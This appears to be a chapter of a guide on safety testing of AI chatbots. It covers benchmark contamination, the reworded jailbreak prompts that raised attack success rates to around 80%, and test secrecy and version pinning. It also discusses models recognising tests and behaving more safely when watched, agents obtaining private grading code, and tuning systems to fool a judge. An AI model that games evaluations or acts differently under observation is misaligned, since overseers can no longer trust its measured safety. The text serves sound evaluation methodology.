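Suppose the bakery's owner had posted her 100 attacks online before the supplier retrained the chatbot. The supplier might then have trained it on her list, which could also explain why the number of working attacks fell from 40 to 4. Contamination is exposure of test cases or scoring material that changes a system's score without an equal change in its safety. If the supplier used the list to make the chatbot better at keeping secrets from everyone, its score and safety would have improved together, and the exposure would have done no harm.

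### How exposure distorts a score

Test prompts can end up in pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns language. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks across 20 benchmarks in four public base models, which have only been pretrained. One model answered a programming problem and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original.

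When a test of ability leaks into training data, the model can learn the answers. Many safety test sets contain only harmful requests, so training on them doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse. It could even teach the model to comply, if the training data also included harmful answers. A model that can't recite a test may still have seen it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in security research, describes a model that could not reproduce any of the original messages even after targeted fine-tuning.

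In refusal training on the published cases, the developer pairs each request with a refusal and trains the model on the pairs. This affects a safety score more directly, but it may improve the model's behavior only on those requests and close variants.

A developer can also tune a system against the judge. If the bakery's judge only searches for the word "cardamom", the supplier can get a perfect score by blocking every reply that contains the word, even if the chatbot still alludes to cardamom by mentioning green pods and Swedish buns. Better judges have the same weakness, because a developer with a copy of the judge can run it on every reply and block the ones it would flag. Unsafe replies that the judge misses would still reach users.

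Reusing a test set to compare versions of a model can distort the score even if the developer never sees a single test case. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions on the same 200 cases, and each version has a true failure rate of 10%. If their failures are unrelated, the best version will fail only about 6% of the cases, by luck. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, they will report an improvement that doesn't exist. The remedy is to run the chosen version on cases that weren't used to choose it.

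*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible example from outside safety. Entrants in a series of competitions ran the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, about 10,000 times over four years. ARC-AGI's creators now suspect that this was enough for entrants to fit their systems to the hidden questions.

Finally, a model may detect a test and behave more carefully than usual. It can do this even with cases it has never seen, if they look like test cases.

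*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the precaution that fails to stop it, and argues that keeping a test set private stops only direct leaks of its items. A model may still have trained on the items' source documents, on text about later events that reveal the answers, or on so many similar items that it has learned the pattern. An agent may also find the answers during the test, for example in leftover files or on the web. The paper doesn't count a model recognizing that it is being tested as contamination, because this gives the model no information about the answers, but it can distort a safety score just as badly.

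### Contamination or repair?

If a developer trains a model on a published attack and the model now resists it, the developer has done what safety testing is for, but has also trained on the test. Which of these matters depends on the claim the test result is used to support.

The claim that the chatbot resists these 100 attacks is true however the supplier made it do so, but the broader claim that it keeps its secret from people who try to get it is true only if it also resists attacks the supplier hasn't seen. Angulo and colleagues take a similar view of ability tests, counting prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score without the ability being tested.

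For the broader claim, a usable criterion is that a gain is a repair to the extent that it carries over to fresh cases with the same harmful aim. Testing this takes two sets of cases, published and fresh, and two models. One model trained on the published cases. The other, the control, is ideally a copy that went through the same training with those cases left out. The tester then calculates:

carry-over = (1 − trained model's ASR ÷ control's ASR, on fresh cases) ÷ (1 − trained model's ASR ÷ control's ASR, on published cases)

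Each bracket applies the formula for a safeguard's effect, treating the extra training as the safeguard. Suppose the owner writes 100 fresh attacks that try to get the cake's secret ingredient. The control fails on 40 published attacks and 40 fresh ones, while the retrained chatbot fails on 4 published attacks and 31 fresh ones. Failures fell by 90% on the published attacks and by 22.5% on the fresh ones, so the carry-over is 25%. Most of the improvement in the published score is therefore specific to her list. With only 100 fresh attacks, the true carry-over could be anything from zero to about half.

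The control matters because fresh attacks may be harder than published ones. If the control failed on 40 published and 80 fresh attacks, and the retrained chatbot on 4 and 8, the chatbot would still fail twice as often on the fresh ones. But it would have 90% fewer failures than the control on both sets, so the improvement would have carried over completely. Outsiders usually have to use an older version of the model as the control, which is less reliable because the developer probably changed other things too.

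The tester also needs harmless questions, because the formula gives full credit to a chatbot that refuses to discuss baking at all.

### How fresh the fresh cases are

Researchers who train models to resist jailbreaks already separate training cases from test cases, some more strictly than others. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 prompts from HarmBench and tests on 100 others from the same set. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also builds its training data from HarmBench, but it tests on two other collections of harmful requests and on harmless requests that look harmful. The second design is a better test of whether training fixed the weakness, because the new cases come from other writers with different habits.

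Prompts in the same test set may be nearly identical. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that, at a strict similarity threshold, over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, were near copies of another prompt in the set. If a researcher randomly splits AdvBench into training and test halves, many test prompts will therefore have a near copy in the training half. A different set isn't always independent either, since 25 of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a later set, came directly from AdvBench.

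Developers can check for this kind of overlap automatically. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for AI agents, compared each test instruction with the most similar one in the guard's training data. At least 99.7% of the test instructions scored below 0.90 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. The paper notes that similarity can't show whether the overlap affected the results, so it also compared the guard with one trained on filtered data. The filtered model did not do systematically worse, which is some evidence that the overlap didn't inflate the guard's results.

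Researchers can measure the effect of a leak most directly by causing one. *Chasing Shadows* did this with models that look for security flaws in code, adding between 20% and 100% of the test set to their training data. The models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed flaws and false alarms, rose almost in a straight line with the size of the leak. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.11. Refusal is a different task, but a guard model is also a classifier that learns from labelled examples, so its developers could run the same experiment.

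### What happens when someone rewords the published cases

Golchin and Wetter tested how much models' refusals depend on the blunt wording of published test sets. They first removed near-duplicates, which left 207 prompts from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. They then had a language model rewrite each prompt to remove openly alarming words while keeping the harmful aim and the details. Where real people or institutions made a request sound alarming, the model set the request in an invented setting instead. They ran the original and reworded versions on ten models. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models and the average for all ten.

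| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Average of ten models | 3.9% | 87.5% | 10.6% | 79.1% |

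GPT-4o looks far safer than Grok 4 on the original HarmBench prompts but does worse on the reworded ones. Someone choosing between them by the published score would learn very little about how they handle more carefully phrased requests. Most of the ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, conclude that alarming words largely drive refusals, and that developers' own safety training and tests probably depend on those words too. The first conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from training on AdvBench and HarmBench, because it has no control model that had no exposure to those sets. Moving a request into fiction is also a well-known way of attacking a model, so an unexposed model might show the same jump. GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged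 the answers. However, the scoring rule was stricter for the reworded requests, where an answer had to be practical as well as unsafe, so a lenient rule doesn't explain the result.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that trigger words matter most in refusals. It compared four groups of 120 prompts, which were either harmful or harmless and either alarming or plain in their wording. In a statistical model of refusals, actual harm multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming wording by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). But all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench. A model trained on AdvBench would refuse its plainly worded requests too, and in this comparison those memorised refusals would look like sensitivity to harm.

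Guard models show a similar drop on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones, while the accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the models' training data may have included the public prompts.

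The two groups of prompts also differ in other ways. By the paper's totals, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that let everything through would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The difference in harmless prompts explains only part of Qwen3Guard's drop, because on harmful prompts alone its score still fell from at least 84% to at most 36%. More than half of the new prompts disguise a harmful request as research or business, while many of the public ones are jailbreaks that people shared in 2022 and 2023.

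Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise. A small gap between performance on old and new prompts isn't enough by itself, because a guard can do equally badly on both. Granite Guardian 3.2, which had the smallest gap, sometimes produced harmful content when it was supposed to classify the prompt.

These results are strong evidence that a low attack success rate on a published set is a poor predictor of the rate on reworded or unfamiliar attacks. They are weaker evidence of contamination, because none of the comparisons had a matched control.

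### BenchRisk and how long benchmarks last

McGregor and colleagues built BenchRisk, a rating system for benchmarks, by examining 26 of them and listing 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. They also list 196 precautions. BenchRisk scores each benchmark separately on five qualities, including longevity, or how well the benchmark will hold up over time.

Each way of failing has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and the risk is one multiplied by the other. Precautions reduce either number, and a benchmark earns points equal to the risk it removes. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate doesn't offer tests on demand, which by the raters' estimate reduces the likelihood by 70%:

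points = (1 × 0.8) − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.56

WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and gets no points. Two precautions that each halve the likelihood together reduce it to a quarter. The system adds up the points for each quality and converts the total to a scale from 0 (the benchmark removes none of the known risk) to 100 (it removes all of it).

AILuminate scores 75 for longevity, the highest of the 26 benchmarks, and AIR-BENCH 2024 scores 4. MLCommons gives the median as 5, though the median of the rounded scores in the BenchRisk paper is 5.5. Academic researchers publish their test data so that others can repeat their work, and BenchRisk deducts points for that. McGregor and colleagues don't attribute the low scores to careless design.

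Several people who built AILuminate, including Sean McGregor and Heather Frase, also wrote BenchRisk. The paper marks the benchmarks with shared authors, but MLCommons calls BenchRisk "independent" when it cites the score. The overlap matters because the severities and reductions are the raters' own estimates. Five of the paper's authors separately scored one benchmark and agreed only moderately. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably favours the benchmarks they examined first, and AILuminate was the second.

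The large gap between AILuminate and most of the others is probably real, since anyone can check that a test set is public. The private version of ARC-AGI, which has no connection with MLCommons, comes second with 52. The exact figure of 75 means less, and it is a prediction based on precautions, not a measurement of how long AILuminate has stayed informative. The paper's comparison of longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks had too few cases to support a conclusion.

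### AILuminate's practice, official and reserve prompts

AILuminate has a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. Each contains 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard category. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request, but keeps the official set confidential. It also holds prompts in reserve to rotate in.

Ghosh and colleagues drew both sets at random from the same pool, so the prompts in each are equally hard on average. A system that does better on the practice set has probably trained on it, so evaluators can detect memorisation without a control model. With 12,000 prompts in each set and a failure rate of around 2%, a gap of half a percentage point would be too large to put down to chance. Within a single hazard category, the gap would need to be more than a point.

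The comparison can't detect a model that has learned the general style of the prompts. Three main suppliers wrote them, so a developer who trains on the practice set may teach its model to recognise those suppliers' habits. The model would then do well on the official set too. Prompts from new writers would be a better test for this kind of learning.

Ghosh and colleagues also keep secret which models make up AILuminate's judge and what data those models were trained on, so that developers can't use the judge as a filter.

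The rules for developers discourage any technique likely to raise the score without a matching rise in safety, which is close to a definition of contamination. A developer may not study the hazard categories and tune a system to selectively refuse questions on them. If a developer advertises a result, the system it sells must have the same weights, standing instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban.

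MLCommons relies on technical checks and periodic declarations from developers to enforce these rules, and some of its defences look weak. Its list of precautions shows that it doesn't search the internet for leaked prompts or plant canaries, unique strings that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the files containing them. The list also mentions a licence that forbids training on the sample prompts, but the published tenth carries a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any reuse with credit.

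### What secrecy costs

A hidden test set stays valid longer, but outsiders can't check it for faults. Golchin and Wetter could count the near-duplicates in AdvBench because anyone can download it. If the official AILuminate set also had near-duplicates, only MLCommons and its partners could find them.

It can be hard to confirm even whether people or language models wrote a test's prompts. MLCommons says people wrote AILuminate's 24,000 prompts, but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that intentionally use language models to produce data. The suppliers had to record whether a language model generated or translated any part of a prompt, so MLCommons could settle the question by publishing how many prompts this applied to.

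Keeping prompts secret also doesn't fully protect them. To test a closed model, MLCommons has to send its prompts through the provider's programming interface, and a provider that keeps its logs then has a copy. Providers can also tell which requests belong to the test, because MLCommons arranges its tests with them in advance. After the first run, the official prompts are no longer new to that provider, and MLCommons can check whether the provider trained on them only by using reserve prompts it has never sent. Each reserve prompt can be used for this check only once. Open-weight models avoid the problem because the tester can run them on its own computers.

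Grading material can leak too. OpenAI says its agents obtained private grading code in July 2026, so hiding scoring material from developers doesn't guarantee that models can't reach it. Angulo and colleagues want testers to report contamination with each score instead of once for the whole benchmark, because what an agent can find depends on its access during that run. They had outside coders examine 41 model releases and evaluation papers, and none addressed all five types of contamination they define. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the audit's more detailed figures are not very reliable.

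MLCommons argues that the method can be open while the prompts stay private. Outsiders could then criticise the rules for choosing and retiring prompts, but they couldn't check whether MLCommons followed them. MLCommons could be more open by publishing prompts after it retires them, as exam boards do with old papers, and by letting a few outside auditors read the current set under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing retired prompts would help developers train on the style of the remaining ones, so it would work best if the people writing the prompts kept changing.

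A hidden test set is usually better for decisions such as whether to buy a chatbot, because a contaminated score is unreliable however carefully outsiders have checked the questions. Researchers studying why a model fails need to read the prompts and responses, so a public set suits them better.

### When a model recognises the test

Neither hidden prompts nor fresh ones stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. If it behaves more carefully when it notices, the attack success rate in the test is a mixture:

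ASR in the test = (share of cases recognised × ASR when recognised) + (share not recognised × ASR when not recognised)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the test cases it recognises as tests and 10% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the cases, its published failure rate is 2.8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95%, the rate falls by nearly half, to about 1.5%. Both models still fail 10% of the time with real attackers, assuming they never mistake a real conversation for a test.

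Recognizing a test can also make a model's score look worse. A model that identifies a scenario as artificial might answer a harmful request on the basis that no one can get hurt, and the test would then overstate the risk.

*EvalSafetyGap* argues that claims about test recognition should state the conditions, the denominator and the scoring procedure. If a developer reports that a model recognised 30% of its tests, the figure might be a share of all responses or only of those with visible reasoning. The model might have mentioned the test unprompted, or only agreed when someone asked. A model may also say yes when asked whether a real conversation is a test, so the tester needs to know how often that happens.

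Comparing a model's failure rate on the cases where it mentioned a test with its rate on the rest can mislead, because the cases it recognises may be the bluntest ones, which it would have refused anyway. A better experiment presents the same harmful request in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark item and one that looks like part of an ordinary conversation, and compares the failure rates. The two forms should be equally clear about what the person wants. Otherwise the experiment will have the same problem as the reworded prompts, where the model may comply with a disguised request because it didn't understand the request's purpose.

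Many published prompts would be easy to recognise as tests. Golchin and Wetter point out that people with bad intentions rarely announce them in the language that AdvBench uses. Cases based on real conversations should be harder to tell from normal use. Developers have millions of conversations to base such cases on, but outside testers mostly have to invent their cases.

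## Version pinning: knowing which system was tested

Suppose the bakery's owner keeps her attacks secret, adds fresh ones, and runs the test in January and again in June. The failure rate drops from 10% to 4%. Both times, her script sent the attacks to the same model name, "cake-assistant". She may have compared two different models, if the supplier put a new one behind that name in April, or measured the effect of a filter the supplier added to the same model. She can't explain the drop until she knows which system answered her each time.

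### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that users can call by its identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect from one snapshot to another. Google Cloud, for example, has an alias that "always points to the latest stable model". Version pinning means calling a snapshot by its identifier instead of an alias, and recording that identifier with the results.

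Aliases let a company use the newest model without editing its software, but they make published trends hard to interpret. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias through the release notes of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A researcher who tested deepseek-chat in two successive summers would have been comparing different models. Because DeepSeek announced the changes, readers could work out which models the researcher had tested, but only if the results included the exact test dates.

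An identifier's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot because Anthropic stopped putting dates in identifiers from the 4.6 generation on. Even Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage, although they describe the new format correctly in another.

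Providers can also redirect a dated identifier to a newer model. In spring 2025 Google offered a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an identifier ending in 03-25, for March 25. In May it released a newer preview and redirected the old identifier to it, so anyone who had pinned the March preview was now testing the May one. A developer quoted Google's announcement that the old identifier "now points to the most recent version (05-06)" in the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025).

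Users reported that the redirection depended on how they accessed the model. The developer who quoted the announcement found that responses from a free experimental identifier with the March date were still labelled as the March version. A user replying in another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, said the March preview was still available through Vertex, Google's cloud service. H_Express, another forum user, complained that Google had not officially said whether dated identifiers were permanent. These details come from users, but Google itself announced the redirection. A tester therefore needs a written commitment from the provider that an identifier will always refer to the same model version.

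### What a pinned identifier fixes

Even a firm commitment usually covers only the model, while the reply a user gets depends on the whole served system.

| Part of the served system | What it does | Does a pinned identifier fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Yes, if the provider commits to it |
| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the computer stores the weights | Often unclear, especially at outside hosts |
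| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | No |
| Filters | Screen requests and replies | No |
| Routing | Chooses the server or model that handles a request | No |
| Sampling method | Picks each word from the model's ranked options | No |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or read files | No |

Anthropic is unusually explicit about what pinning fixes. It doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as minor and occasional. They matter more to a safety tester than to most customers, because the tester may be trying to measure those classifiers. If the bakery's owner pins the model and tests its filter twice, the filter may have changed between the tests.

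The system prompt is easier to control through the programming interface (API), where the tester usually writes it and can save a copy. In a chatbot app, the provider writes it and can change it at any time. Tools also bring in outside material. A model that searches the web may read different pages tomorrow, so a tester who wants a repeatable result has to supply saved copies of the pages.

Numerical precision matters most for open-weight models, which many companies host. A host can save memory by storing the weights with fewer digits, a technique called quantization. The rounding slightly changes how the model ranks possible words, which could change its answer when refusing and complying are nearly equally likely. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts and found that only Together AI published the precision it used. It served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4,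 while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision.

Filters also vary between hosts. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own interface doesn't. The same GPT-5 model could therefore have two different attack success rates, and both could be correct.

A provider can also fix a fault without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that in September 2026, three days after release, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised users who send images to rerun their evaluations. A tester who hid attacks in images and ran them before and after the fix would have tested two different systems under the same name. The fix might even have raised the attack success rate, as an improvement in decoding ciphers can.

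OpenAI publicly tied this update to a named version and a date, so it was not a silent update (a change to a system's behaviour that the provider doesn't publicly document in this way). A tester could still miss the notice, so it is worth reading the provider's changelog for the period between two runs before interpreting a difference in their results.

### Repeatable answers and repeatable versions

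Testers often try to make results repeatable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model outputs a word other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, it always outputs the most likely word. Some interfaces also accept a seed, a number that makes the random choices the same in each run. Both settings reduce variation between runs of one snapshot, but some variation can remain, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found when they repeated identical prompts.

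Neither setting keeps a snapshot available, so Abraham and Bucknall distinguish these controls from reproducible replay, which means running the same version again later. If the supplier replaces the bakery's chatbot, the new one may answer just as consistently at a temperature of zero but give entirely different answers.

A low temperature can also hide risk. Suppose an attack gets the chatbot to reveal the secret ingredient on 20% of tries at normal settings. At a temperature of zero, the chatbot may refuse every time, so the test would score the attack as a failure. But a customer who tried it ten times at normal settings would have an 89% chance of success.

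Some developers no longer let testers set the temperature. OpenAI doesn't accept custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, and Google deprecated the setting for its Gemini API in July 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the October 21, 2026 version of the company's interface. Testers of these models have to run each case several times and report how often it fails, which is also a better measure of risk.

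### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall wanted to know whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users get. They wrote 29 questions for nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and four more for seven hosting services. Topics included version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports.

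One researcher scored every company from public documents and ordinary access to its interface, and linked each score to a piece of evidence. A second researcher checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but didn't score the companies independently, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Meta's interface was partly behind a waiting list during the study, so its score may be low partly because the researchers couldn't inspect everything.

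The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals.

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of identifiers that users can pin | 5 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the snapshot tested | 1, in part |
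| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served system is the one tested | 0 |

Eight of the nine companies keep a public changelog, but most entries announce new models and prices. Only three or four companies describe how existing models' behaviour has changed (the paper gives both figures), and two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

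The last row of the table sets a demanding standard. The provider supplies any dated identifier that comes with a reply, and outsiders have to trust that it is accurate. Independent proof would probably require outside inspectors or special hardware. But a provider could name the tested snapshot in one line of its safety report, which would help testers more than most of the other items on the scorecard.

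In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Some of the figures for dangerous abilities, though, are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. The highest result is a cautious estimate of what a model might be able to do, but it doesn't describe the system that customers get.

Abraham and Bucknall also conclude that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid using their services to build competing products. They count this as a restriction in their scorecard because a company could use such a clause against testers. That reading is strict, since outside researchers regularly publish safety tests of these companies' models. Rival developers probably face a greater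 risk. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports cited benchmarking as one of the concerns.

### Following the chain of custody for GPT-5

In criminal cases, a chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and when. Abraham and Bucknall use the term for the evidence that links a published evaluation to the system a provider actually serves. As a first test, they ask whether the report gives a unique identifier for the system, whether users can still call the system by that identifier, and whether the report has enough detail for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

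This section uses GPT-5 as its example because OpenAI documented it in unusual detail. Suppose an auditor wants to check the claim in GPT-5's system card that its reasoning model gave safe responses to at least 99.5% of a set of known jailbreaks. The card calls this model gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI's interface offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The date matches GPT-5's release, so the auditor might reasonably guess that the two are the same, but the card doesn't confirm it.

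If the auditor then measures 98%, it could mean that OpenAI tested a different snapshot, that the filters have changed since, that the auditor's test differs from OpenAI's, or that the card is wrong. The scoring rules are also uncertain, because OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service and the auditor can't tell which revision applied during the original test.

OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. After that, the auditor won't be able to run the test through ordinary access, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model beyond its shutdown date.

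Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score reflects missing public evidence, not misconduct, so this failure doesn't show that OpenAI misreported anything. The missing evidence matters most when an outside result disagrees with the published one, because nobody outside the company can find out why they differ.

### An audit that also queried the models

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a similar audit of seven model developers and six hosts. None of the 13 met its full chain-of-custody standard, which required a versioned model in the safety evaluation, a visible identifier for the version being served, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows earlier safety claims. Both audits relied on public documentation, probably including many of the same pages, so their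 findings are not fully independent.

The ICML paper also includes four small experiments, each of which looked for a different kind of variation:

- **Response type:** a model may steer a user away from a harmful request without openly refusing it. A judge that looks only for refusals could score such a reply wrongly.
- **Serving context:** DeepSeek V3's behaviour varied between endpoints, the network addresses through which users reach a model.
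- **Language:** the behaviour of a single deployment varied with the language of the request.
- **Time:** the researchers repeated queries for 30 days at settings meant to remove randomness.

The experiments showed that behaviour can vary in all four ways, but not why. The language result could occur without any update, since a fixed model can easily be safer in English than in another language. The variation over 30 days could come from a changed filter, a different server or the small differences that remain at low-randomness settings. Statistical tests can help separate a real change from noise, but they can't show which part of the system changed.

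### What a content hash adds

The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the deployed files. Changing any part of the files changes the code. Users can still call older versions by their hashes, so a tester who records the hash in January can request exactly the same files in June. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies in their sample, and they argue that this isn't due to a technical limitation.

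Calculating a hash of a model's weights takes very little compute. Keeping old versions available is harder, because a large model occupies expensive hardware even if few people use it. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones. A provider could still publish a hash of the weights in its safety report, even if it later retires the model. The hash wouldn't reveal the weights, but an auditor with access to the company's servers could later use it to check whether the servers held the same files.

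A hash covers only the files used to compute it. If a host runs a separate filter in front of the model, the hash stays the same when the filter changes. The hash also doesn't cover the hardware, the tester's system prompt or any web pages that the model reads. A remote user gets the hash from the host, so they have to trust that the host is running the version that matches it.

A matching hash lets testers repeat their own earlier runs, which is useful for tracking changes. It doesn't show that the deployed system is the one covered by the developer's safety report, unless that report lists the same hash.

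### Snapshots disappear

Providers publish different terms for withdrawing old models.

| Provider | Notice before withdrawal | What usually happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants, but possibly 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
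| Google | Varied in 2026 from none in the changelog to over 3 months | They fail, or a newer model answers them |

OpenAI allows itself to give less than its stated minimum notice before shutting down a model if it has safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, which it will shut down in January 2027. Both appear to be generally available models, and the schedule doesn't explain the shorter notice. Testers should therefore treat the stated minimum as a guide and run important comparisons early.

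These withdrawals affect results that other researchers may want to check. CAISI's 2025 hijacking study used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired a year after its release. Anthropic has also retired two of the four models in its browser agent comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and will retire a third, Claude Opus 4.5, on January 22, 2027. The fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, has no scheduled retirement. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again, but hasn't given a date.

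An outside host may offer a model for longer than its developer does. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. This gives testers extra time, but the host may use different filters, so they should run some cases through both the host and the developer before the developer retires the model.

A failed request at least shows the tester that the model is gone. But if the test script counts any reply without harmful content as safe, it will count the error messages as safe too, and a retired model will get a perfect score.

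A redirected request is harder to notice because the test keeps producing plausible results. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google first noted the switch in its changelog on the day it took effect. A tester who pinned Gemini 3.7 Flash and tested it monthly would have collected at most two months of results from that model, then results from Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled as 3.7.

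Providers can also redirect requests for longer-lived models. On September 18, Google said it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. But since December 1, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google's notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. According to the same notes, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. A test script can compare the version reported in each reply with the version it requested, and stop if they differ. This catches a redirection only if the provider reports the version accurately.

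Before a snapshot disappears, the tester should run the newest version of the corpus on it and save every response in full. Another judge can rescore the saved responses years later, but nobody can test the old model on new attacks once it is gone. A tester who downloads an open-weight model can keep testing it, but the download doesn't include the filters and tools of a hosted product built on that model.

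### A pinned test may describe a system few people use

A snapshot can remain available through an API long after it leaves the consumer product. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT but left API access unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). It did the same with GPT-5.1 in March. A test of GPT-5.1 through the API in December 2026 can be accurate, but it describes a model that ChatGPT stopped offering almost nine months earlier.

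A model can lose most of its users before it is withdrawn. Shortly before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to OpenAI's figure, reported by Fortune (2026). Fortune estimated that this could still be about 100,000 people, so the model's safety mattered. But a low attack success rate for GPT-4o would have been little evidence of how well the other 99.9% were protected.

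A tester who uses an alias for the newest model stays close to the current product, but can't attribute a change in the score to a known version. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest alias follows the model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it in August, October and November 2026. The alias also doesn't necessarily include ChatGPT's own system prompt, filters and tools.

To compare two filters, the bakery's owner should pin the snapshot so that everything else stays the same. To find out whether customers can get the secret ingredient today, she should test the chatbot on her website, with whatever the supplier is currently running, and record the date. A company that builds its product on a pinned snapshot can use one test for both purposes if the test includes the company's own prompts and filters.

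### Pinning the judge and the test software

A score can change even if the tested system is fixed, because the judge is often a language model that can change too. Suppose the owner saves 100 replies from her chatbot, and the judge marks 10 as unsafe. The judge's provider then redirects its alias to a new model, which marks 14 of the same replies as unsafe. The measured failure rate rises by four percentage points, although the replies are the same.

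She can detect this by having both judges score the same saved replies. If she also has people label a sample, she can see which judge is more accurate instead of assuming the newer one is. When a judge has to change, rescoring the old replies with the new judge makes the two years' scores comparable.

Companies also retire the models that testers use as judges. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 to judge whether reworded requests got harmful answers, and OpenAI will shut down the model's November 2025 snapshot on April 1, 2027. After that, researchers won't be able to use the same judge on newer models through the normal interface. For a long series of tests, an open-weight judge stored by the tester is safer, although it may be less accurate than the best closed model.

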